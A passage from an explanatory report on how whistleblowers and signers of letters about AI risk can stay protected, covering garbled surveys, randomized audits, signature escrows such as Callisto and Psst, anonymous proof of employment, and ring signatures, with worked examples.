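Neither chatting nor leaving out the team details had a clear effect by itself. Chatting may even have put men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

### Deniability or reassurance

Workers may have spoken up because the interviewer sounded reassuring, without thinking much about the garbling. Interviewers using the garbling script told workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were "fully protected". The script for direct questions did not include these promises, although all workers had heard a general assurance of confidentiality at the start.

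Boudreau and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. After the three harassment questions, they asked every worker directly about another sensitive matter, such as whether a supervisor had refused to pass on a leave request. If garbling had simply made people trust the interviewer, the garbled group should have said yes to this more often too, but they didn't. Most workers also seem to have understood the system, since only 8.8% got either of two test questions wrong. When the researchers counted that 8.8% as having said no, garbling still raised reports of each type by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

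They concede that this doesn't settle the matter and designed a larger trial to test it. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to interview 5,377 workers, with similar reassurances in every group. The system switches 20% of answers in one garbled group and only 1% in another. In the example of 100 employees, a recorded yes would have a 92% chance of being real at the 1% rate, so workers would have hardly any protection. If workers report as much at 1% as at 20%, they can't be responding to the size of the protection. They may not follow the arithmetic, or they may value any deniability at all, especially if they expect a vengeful manager not to know the rate.

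The trial also asks whether anyone has died in an accident at the factory, which the researchers can check against newspapers. Extra yes answers to this question would suggest that garbling produces false reports. The trial was due to end in March 2026, and the registry entry, Boudreau (2026), lists no results. The team has already replicated the main effect in a separate survey and a pilot, but those results don't show which part of the method causes it.

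### What a phone survey leaves out

Answering a question by phone is much easier than making a real complaint. The company received only overall results, so no supervisor was investigated because of one worker's answer or had an occasion to retaliate. When a complaint leads to action, the person accused has a reason to look for its source. The interviewer heard the true answer, so workers still had to trust one person, much as anonymous signers of the February 2026 letter had to trust a single organiser. The researchers discarded all 101 interviews by one interviewer who didn't follow the procedure for recording answers.

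The survey suggests how much harassment a company can miss. Among the workers who reported sexual harassment when asked directly, 68% said they had already reported it through the factory's own channels. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that the company would therefore have heard from about 1.9% of its workers. From the garbled interviews, they estimate that at least 7.7% had been harassed, about four times as many.

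Garbled reports also limit what a company can fairly do, because many of the recorded complaints can be false (nearly two-thirds in the example of 100 employees). VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary, suggests sending a manager on a training course or reviewing their conduct more thoroughly, but not dismissing them without further investigation.

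The researchers also concluded that victims are often isolated. Of the teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did. If so, a company that waits for two complaints before it investigates will miss most cases, and so will escrow, which holds a report sealed until another one matches it. But the estimate is based on about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If 7.7% of an average team had experienced sexual harassment, it would have about four victims, most of them outside the seven. Victims may therefore have had more potential co-signers than the 8% figure suggests, though they might not have known about one another.

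### When an inspection gives the reporter away

An investigation can expose a reporter even if nobody leaks the report. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) give the example of an employee who confidentially tells an outside auditor about a problem. If the auditor soon inspects the company and only a few people knew of the problem, the company can guess who talked. They think this matters especially for AI developers, whose staff are likely to notice dangers before outsiders do. They propose that the auditor choose partly at random which company to inspect.

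Richter and Kusner assume an employer who knows how the auditor makes decisions, sees every inspection, knows about every report except one, and has to guess whether that last report exists. They require that adding or removing one report changes the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most a fixed amount, δ. They prove that seeing the inspections then raises the employer's chance of guessing correctly by at most half of δ. If δ is 0.1, an employer who would otherwise be right half the time will be right at most 55% of the time.

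A simple way to add randomness is to sometimes pick a company at random and otherwise pick the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this is nearly useless under their requirement, because it can beat chance by at most δ. With ten companies and a δ of 0.1, the auditor would inspect the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Their own method adds random noise to the running count of reports about each company and sends the auditor to the company with the highest noisy count. The noise needed grows very slowly with the number of inspections, so if reports about one company pile up, the auditor will nearly always choose it. So far they have tested this only in simulations.

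The guarantee covers one report, so if the same person files three, the limit on what the employer can learn about them triples. Much the same should apply to five colleagues whom the employer expects to act as a group, because evidence that the group reported is evidence against each member. The employer in the example could then be right up to 75% of the time instead of 55%. Acting together makes an inspection more likely, but it also makes it easier for the employer to tell who asked for one.

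### Leaving it to someone else

When several people know about a problem, each can hope that another will report it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Game theorists study a similar situation, the volunteer's dilemma, in which one report is enough to solve the problem for everyone. Suppose reporting harms a person a fifth as much as solving the problem benefits them. If two people know, the theory predicts that each will report with a probability of 80%, so there is a 4% chance that nobody does. If ten people know, each reports with a probability of only 16%, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17%.

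Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, tested whether people behave like this in an experiment based on the ultimatum game. In that game, a proposer offers to split a pot of money, and the other players can reject the offer, which normally leaves everyone with nothing. In this version, only the proposer and some of the other players (the insiders) knew the size of the pot, and the insiders could reveal it to the outsiders.

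When the pot was small, a low offer could be fair but look mean, and outsiders might reject it and cost everyone money. Insiders therefore had a financial reason to reveal the pot's size. When the pot was large, a low offer was mean, and an insider who exposed the proposer could only be doing it for the outsiders' sake.

In the same team's working paper, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016), insiders who stood to gain from speaking did not leave it to others, even though they would have earned more if somebody else had spoken. This is contrary to the volunteer's dilemma. When the only motive was altruistic, the presence of other insiders made people much less likely to speak. Grimm and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing policy should make sure people see a gain for their own group, and that it needn't worry about insiders relying on one another.

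The players had no jobs to lose, so the experiment leaves out the main reason real insiders keep quiet. It also measures the effect of how many people could report, whereas safety in numbers depends on how many do. These can have opposite effects. A researcher with a thousand worried colleagues may feel less need to speak up, but is better protected once several hundred of them have.

### From confidential answers to public signatures

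Most people who sign a letter about AI risk don't expect any special personal gain, so they resemble the insiders with the large pot. This suggests that many will leave it to others. Unlike in the game, though, one signature isn't enough. The second and the fiftieth each make a letter more convincing, so a potential signer has less excuse to leave it to someone else. The excuse gets better as the list grows, though, and the 1,135th signer of "Pacing the Frontier" could reasonably have thought that one more name would make no difference.

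If Grimm and colleagues are right, organisers could attract more signers by adding something that would help the signers themselves, such as a demand for enough time to test models. Such a demand would also strengthen the signers' position under US labour law.

As in the Bangladesh experiment, professionals who fear being identified probably report less than they know, so a short list of named signers is poor evidence that few colleagues agree. The experiment can't show how much less professionals report. The workers in it had on average under seven years of schooling and were describing mistreatment they had suffered themselves, while engineers signing a letter are mostly giving an opinion about a danger to everyone.

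Garbling itself would not work for a public letter. The organisers would have to print the names of people who hadn't signed, and even if those people agreed, readers couldn't tell which signatures were real.

A garbled survey could instead estimate how many of the people who didn't sign the 2026 letters agree with those who did. Suppose an outside body asked 1,000 employees of an AI company whether their team had skipped a safety test under pressure, and 10% wanted to say yes. If the computer decided separately for each person whether to switch a no to a yes, the garbling would add a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points. If it instead chose exactly 200 people in advance whose noes would be switched, as in the Bangladesh experiment's fixed batches, the error would fall to about 0.5 points.

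Fixed numbers are risky in small teams, though. If the computer selects exactly two people in a team of ten and the file contains three yeses, a manager who knows the rule can be certain that at least one complaint is real. If it decides separately for each person, all three could be due to chance. So the survey could safely fix the number across the whole company, but it shouldn't fix the number within each team, and not recording teams at all would be safer.

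## Designs that gather signers before anyone is exposed: escrow and ring signatures

A garbled survey can show that many employees share a worry, but it doesn't produce a letter. Somebody has to start one by approaching a colleague, and that organizer has no group to hide in until a few people have agreed. SpaceX targeted these organizers when it dismissed the employees who had written and circulated the letter about Musk.

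The organiser's risk grows quickly with the number of people approached. Suppose an organiser needs 19 colleagues to sign, only half of those approached will, and each person approached has a 2% chance of telling a manager. The organiser must approach about 38 people, and the chance that at least one of them tells a manager is about 54%. The last colleague to join has approached nobody and signs a list that is nearly full.

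*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) compares people who are afraid to come forward first to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice. There may be a killer whale in the water, so each penguin waits for another to dive and none of them eats. Mark MacGann, who gave journalists more than 100,000 records from inside Uber, admits that he waited many months for a colleague to go first, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

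An escrow collects signatures in secret and releases them all at once, so no signer is exposed before the others. A ring signature lets someone sign in public while revealing only that they belong to a listed group.

### Sealing names until there are enough

Ayres and Unkovic designed an escrow for complaints of sexual harassment. A victim leaves a complaint with an independent holder, who forwards it only after a set number of people have complained about the same person. Depositors can't tell whether anyone came before them, so nobody knowingly goes first. The complaints are also more credible, because nobody can copy one that is still sealed.

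The same idea works for a letter. Suppose employees of a company want to publish a warning only if 20 of them sign it by name:

1. An outside organisation publishes the text and promises to release no names until 20 employees have signed.
2. An employee proves that they work at the company. Software on their own device then encrypts their name, which means scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it.
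3. The escrow counts the sealed names. At 19, nobody has seen any of them.
4. When the twentieth arrives, the escrow opens all 20 and publishes them together.

If the count stops at 14, the employer knows that a letter is waiting for signatures but not whether anyone has signed it. Someone still has to tell the staff about the letter, but that can be an outsider, whom the company can't fire.

The safety of the names depends on whoever holds them. The February 2026 letter relied on one organiser to review its anonymous signatures, and an escrow run by one person would have the same weakness for as long as the letter stayed open, which might be months.

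Splitting the key to each name among several organisations reduces this danger. Suppose the key is the number 7. The signer's device picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and sends the point (1, 10) to a newspaper, (2, 13) to a law firm and (3, 16) to a university. Lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so the newspaper can't tell 7 from any other key. Any two of the three organisations can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock.

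*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype along these lines. More than half of the organisations have to cooperate before anyone can read a deposit. The organisations agree to wait for 20 signers, but a majority of them could break that rule and read deposits early. They should therefore have different interests and preferably be in different countries.

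### How many signatures to wait for

Waiting for more names makes a release safer but less likely. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where a harassing professor has up to four victims. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without waiting for others, and that 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent would use an escrow.

In Ayres and Unkovic's model, an escrow that released complaints in pairs raised a harasser's chance of facing an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, although nearly three-quarters of the sealed complaints were never matched. When the escrow waited for three complaints, 97% stayed sealed, and harassers were slightly safer than with no escrow. They chose the model's assumptions by informally asking professors and students, so the exact figures mean little.

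A letter is more likely to succeed because it can draw on hundreds of potential signers instead of four. If 200 employees agree with the text and each has a 12% chance of signing, the escrow will collect about 24 names on average. It has about an 84% chance of reaching 20 names but only about a 12% chance of reaching 30, so an organiser who sets the threshold a little too high will probably get nothing.

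Arun and colleagues instead let each depositor choose the smallest group they are willing to be revealed in. Suppose three people have chosen 2, 3 and 5. The system releases no deposits, because no group among them is large enough for all of its members. If a fourth person chooses 3, the system releases the deposits of the people who chose 2, 3 and 3, and keeps the other one sealed. Arun and colleagues think someone accusing an employer might want 50 others, or even 5,000, since one or two may be little better than none.

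If each person signing a letter could set how many names it needs before their own is released, bold and cautious people could sign the same text. If 12 employees are content with a dozen names and 30 others want at least 50, the 12 can publish at once, and the other 30 names stay sealed until eight more people sign. Ayres and Unkovic considered such a system but preferred a fixed number. They thought it would be hard to explain to depositors why a complaint was still sealed after their own condition seemed to have been met, and they expected individual thresholds to lead to fewer investigations.

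An escrow can also silence people who would otherwise have spoken. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly, adding an escrow lowered the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some of those victims filed sealed complaints that were never matched. The harm could be greater if an engineer who knows of an urgent danger spends months waiting for 19 colleagues to join. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a sealed complaint into an open one at any time.

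### Callisto

Callisto, an organisation that supports survivors of sexual assault at US universities, has run an escrow for years. A survivor creates an account with a university email address. According to Callisto, they then enter their contact details, the state where the assault happened, and something that identifies the offender, such as a phone number or social media account. The software encrypts everything before it reaches Callisto's servers, as Callisto's head explains in Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*.

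When a second survivor names the same offender, a lawyer can decrypt both entries. Rajan, who presented the system for Callisto, says the lawyer speaks to each survivor separately before connecting them. They can then report together, report alone or do nothing.

Ayres and Unkovic preferred to send matched complaints straight to the authorities. They worried that if people could look at a match without committing themselves, some would make false deposits to find out who else had complained. Callisto's approach gives survivors more control and seems better suited to people who haven't decided whether they want an investigation.

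In 2018 the system covered 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, according to Arun and colleagues. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* reports that the system had reached over half a million students on 38 campuses by the summer of 2022, and Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025) reports that people on 477 campuses had accounts by April 2025. These figures count access and accounts, so they don't measure how often two survivors have found each other. Many users may only want the separate feature for keeping a private record of an assault.

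Arun and colleagues also report that survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't, and that the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. The fivefold difference probably overstates Callisto's effect, because people who look up a reporting site are more likely to be thinking of reporting already.

Callisto's small trigger suits its purpose. Ayres and Unkovic cite a study of labour arbitration cases in which harassers had 2.3 victims on average, so waiting for a third victim would miss many harassers. An employee who wants to criticise an AI company has far more potential allies, but usually needs more than one of them to join.

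### Psst and AI insiders

The nonprofit Psst has adapted Callisto's idea for workers in technology companies and government. It opened its online "safe" in January 2025. Depositors choose their industry, employer and subject from lists, and can either talk to a lawyer at once or leave the information sealed until someone with a similar concern turns up. According to TIME, Psst puts two people in touch only if both consent.

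Psst is the closest thing to an escrow in use among AI staff. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, a project page from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which builds tools for Psst, gives "AI safety" as an example subject. AIWI lists Psst among the organisations that AI insiders can turn to.

In its first year Psst received about 100 requests for help and 55 deposits, and found at least one match, according to GIJN. Most people wanted a lawyer straight away. Many insiders may care more about getting advice than finding a colleague, or they may not know that Psst offers matching, which co-founder Jennifer Gibson says it needs to publicise. The sample is too small to show whether escrow works for companies. As of August 2025, Psst's staff still compared deposits by hand while they developed software to do it (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve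 AI oversight*).

Matching is harder for Psst than for a letter, because Psst's depositors write their own accounts, while signers of a letter all agree to the same words. Two reports labelled "AI safety" at the same company could be about a skipped test and a badly secured server, and joining them would give neither person a witness. Ayres and Unkovic warn of this in harassment cases, where matching a serious complaint with a trivial one can leave the serious complainant practically alone. Narrower categories would avoid bad matches but would leave more deposits sealed.

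Gibson has noticed that whistleblowers who come forward as a group tend to fare better than those who do so alone. One of Psst's first cases involved several former Microsoft employees who revealed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions. She says Microsoft couldn't immediately tell which of them had provided the information.

### False signatures and court orders

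An employer that wants to find out who has signed could fill the list itself. If 19 loyal managers sign a letter that needs 20 names, the first genuine signer triggers the release and is exposed. Checking work email addresses doesn't prevent this, because the employer runs the email system and can create as many fake employee accounts as it likes.

Arun and colleagues try to discourage employers from planting false deposits by tying each deposit to a proven identity, such as a passport, so that a release also exposes the people who made the false ones. If nineteen managers made false deposits to unmask an employee, they would have publicly signed a criticism of their own company. They could explain afterwards that they had been setting a trap, but the embarrassment might not stop a determined employer. Letting signers choose how many names must be released together helps more. A false deposit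 in this system can uncover only the deposits released with it, so an employee who asked for 50 names would stay hidden until the employer had found 49 others.

Ayres and Unkovic suggest forbidding withdrawals for a year or two, which prevents someone from signing, seeing whether anything comes out, and then withdrawing. They would also let the holder reject deposits made in bad faith. This conflicts with strong encryption, since nobody can judge a deposit they can't read. The conflict hardly matters for a letter, because a false signer agrees to the same text as everyone else.

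Publishing the running total is also risky. A counter showing 17 out of 20 would encourage hesitant people to sign, but it would also inform the employer. Ayres and Unkovic point out that one more complaint across all of Yale would mean little to a guilty professor, while one more at its law school, just after an incident, could reveal to the professor who had complained. They suggest publishing totals for large institutions on fixed dates, for instance twice a term.

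The employer might also go to court. When Psst launched, TIME reported that one of Psst's lawyers could use the decryption key and that an opponent might sue to obtain it. Legal privilege protects what clients tell Psst's lawyers, but not from people who break the law. Arun and colleagues' design leaves no single organisation with anything useful to hand over. If three organisations in three countries each hold a fragment of every name, a court order against one of them would not reveal any names.

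The Harvard lab added a further safeguard to the system it built for Psst in 2025. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that the depositor's device first encrypts the report so that only the final recipient, such as a lawyer or journalist, can read it, and then splits the encrypted report among independent servers. If the server operators conspired to open it early, they would get only scrambled text. The recipient could decrypt the report but has no fragments until there is a match. The lab has published this as a working prototype.

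The timing of a deposit can reveal who made it, even if the contents are perfectly sealed. If a manager knows that one employee was upset on Monday and an escrow receives something on Tuesday, the manager can guess who sent it. Arun and colleagues recommend that everyone register long before they have anything to report, ideally when they join the company. In their system the organisations also file meaningless deposits at random times, which look the same as real ones. Arun and colleagues criticise the design in *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) because one of its servers learns who is making an entry, though not whom they accuse. An offender who broke into that server and found a recent victim's name could guess whom the victim had accused.

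### Proving employment without showing the account

An escrow needs proof that its signers work where they say they do. The easiest proof is a message to a work address, but that leaves a trace in the employer's mail system. Several projects since 2024 have tried to get the same proof without leaving a trace.

Trapp describes three methods that the Harvard lab built. One uses the company's own network. Large companies have known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can detect that a visitor is connecting from inside one. The visitor's software disguises the connection as a visit to another large website. Afterwards, the server issues a signed token as evidence that an unnamed person was on that company's network.

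Another method relies on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, which have often already verified a user's work email. A browser extension produces a cryptographic proof of what the site sent to the browser, with the name and full address hidden. This also works for former employees who verified their address before they left.

The lab's remaining method uses the signature that mail servers automatically attach to outgoing email. The software generates a random grocery list, and the employee sends it from their work address to their personal one. The signature shows that the email left the company's server, and the list shows that this employee wrote it.

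StealthNote, an app from 2025, uses a Google login. When someone signs in to an outside service with Google, Google sends the service a signed token containing the person's name, email address and company domain. Lisa A. (2025) explains in *StealthNote* that the app has Google include a fingerprint of the user's message in the token. The browser then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Google signed a token containing this fingerprint and the company's domain without revealing the user's name or email address. Those stay on the user's device. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a small project that uses the same technique for whistleblowers' reports.

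| Method | What vouches for the employee | What the employer might still see |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The company's own network | What looks like a visit to a large website |
| LinkedIn or GitHub | An earlier check of the work address | Nothing new, on a personal device |
| Grocery list | The signature on an outgoing email | An odd email to a personal address |
| StealthNote | A login through Google | A record that the account signed in to StealthNote |

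The LinkedIn method looks safest for most AI staff, because the work email check happened earlier and for an ordinary reason. An employer that had read about the grocery list method could search its mail server for employees who had sent themselves shopping lists. The network method fails if the company monitors the device, and Trapp notes that visitors can be on a company's network too. StealthNote is a poor fit for Google employees, because their employer would issue the token.

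There is no public record of AI staff using any of these methods for a joint letter. StealthNote's early users came mainly from cryptocurrency companies and universities, and most of them posted greetings, according to BitDegree. These proofs also don't show by themselves how many people wrote a set of messages, so ten posts from the same company could come from ten employees or from one.

### How a ring signature works

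*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced ring signatures with the example of a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would identify the source, and an unsigned message could have come from anyone. A ring signature proves that one of the ministers wrote the message without showing which.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on the same team, and Ben wants to publish a warning. Each of them has a public key, which anyone can use, and a private key, which only its owner has. Anyone can use Ben's public key to turn one number into another, but finding the number that produces a given result requires his private key.

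1. Ben's software derives a mixing rule from the text of the warning. In this simplified version, the rule is to multiply by 7, add 13 and keep the last two digits.
2. He picks a random starting number, 20.
3. He picks random numbers for the others, 58 for Ana and 5 for Chloe. Their public keys turn these into 34 and 71.
4. He now goes round the ring. At each person he adds their result to the running number and applies the rule. After Ana the running number is 91, because 20 + 34 = 54 and 54 × 7 + 13 = 391.
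5. The ring has to end where it began, at 20. Working backwards through Chloe, Ben finds that the number before her must be 30, because 30 + 71 = 101, which leaves 01, and 1 × 7 + 13 = 20. To get from 91 to 30, his own result has to be 40, because 91 + 40 = 131, which leaves 31, and 31 × 7 + 13 = 230.
6. He uses his private key to find the number that his public key turns into 40, which is 61.

Ben publishes the warning with the three public keys, the starting number 20, and the numbers 58, 61 and 5. Anyone can apply the public keys to the last three numbers to get 34, 40 and 71, then go round the ring and check that the running number goes from 20 to 91 to 30 and back to 20.

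An observer can't tell who closed the ring. If Ana had written the warning, she could have picked 61 for Ben and 5 for Chloe at random and used her private key to find 58. She would have been just as likely to produce the same published numbers. Each of the three therefore has a one in three chance of being the author. Rivest and colleagues prove that even unlimited computing power wouldn't improve an observer's guess.

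An outsider without any of the private keys gets stuck at the last step. With two-digit numbers they could try all the possibilities, but real keys are hundreds of digits long. The real scheme also mixes the numbers with a proper encryption method, because Rivest and colleagues found that a forger could cheat if the ring only added them up. Changing the warning changes the mixing rule, so the ring no longer closes.

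Ben needed only Ana's and Chloe's public keys, not their permission. Nobody had to organise the group, and there is no list of names for a court to demand. Even a journalist under a judge's order couldn't identify him. But Ana and Chloe are now suspects in something they may never have heard of, just as a garbled survey can cast suspicion on people whose answers it switches.

A ring can include only people whose public keys the signer can find. Many software engineers have published theirs on GitHub, while policy and communications staff mostly haven't, so a ring at an AI company would probably consist of engineers. Adding members takes very little computing time, though the signature gets longer because it has to list everyone.

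Rivest and colleagues also offer a way to claim authorship later. The signer generates the other members' numbers from a secret starting value, or seed, instead of picking them at random. Publishing the seed proves who signed. This could help a whistleblower who decides to come forward, but it weakens the guarantee of anonymity, because someone with enough computing power could find the seed.

### Counting signers who stay hidden

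A basic ring signature shows that somebody in the ring signed, but three signatures from the same ring could all come from one person. Cryptographers later developed linkable versions, in which each signature also carries a tag computed from the signer's private key. The same key always gives the same tag, so six signatures with six different tags come from six different keys. Nobody can work out the key from the tag. The organisers of the February 2026 letter had trouble with duplicates. With these tags, they could have deleted all personal data and still recognised anyone who signed twice.

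The tags also give an employer a new way to look for the author. Ana can't prove in the basic version that she didn't write Ben's warning, but in a linkable version she can, by producing her own tag and showing that it doesn't match. A manager could ask everyone in the ring to do this and see who refuses. That would be crude and very visible in many workplaces, but an employer that searches phones might try it.

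Threshold versions prove that at least a given number of members signed. In the basic ring, Ben could pick every number freely except one, which he needed a private key to find. A threshold of two leaves two such numbers, so two members have to take part. They have to produce the signature together, so someone again has to be the first to ask. In a ring of three with a threshold of two, each member also has a 67% chance of having signed.

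Linkable signatures don't require signers to cooperate, and an escrow could collect them. Twenty employees who didn't know of one another could each send a linkable signature on the same letter, and the escrow would publish the letter when it had 20 different tags. It would never hold any names, so neither a thief nor a court could get them from it. False signatures from managers would inflate the count but expose nobody. The letter would have no named signers, which makes it weaker than "Right to Warn", whose seven named signers staked their reputations on it. But readers wouldn't have to trust an organiser's word that the 20 signers belonged to the ring.

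### What the mathematics can't hide

A ring signature guarantees that the signature itself gives no clue to which member signed, but the employer can still use everything else it knows. Ben could list 500 colleagues in his ring, but they won't hide him if his warning describes a test that only a few of them saw.

Signing more than once also shrinks the pool of suspects. Suppose the same person signs one letter in March and another in September, each time with a ring of 500 current employees. If 350 people are in both rings and the employer realises that the letters share an author, the pool falls from 500 to 350. Linkable tags make the shared author easy to spot, unless the tag depends on the letter as well as the key, so that the same person gets a different tag for each letter.

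An author's writing style can also give them away, especially at a company that can compare a warning with years of internal messages. When twenty people sign an agreed text, only the drafter's style is exposed, and an outsider could write the draft. Signers who add comments, as some did to "Pacing the Frontier", expose their own style too.

A ring signature doesn't hide what people do on their computers either. Psst's site repeatedly reminds visitors not to use a work device, according to GIJN, and Arun and colleagues assume depositors will hide their internet addresses with an anonymity network such as Tor. A ring signature wouldn't have protected Reality Winner, whom the FBI traced through printing and email records.
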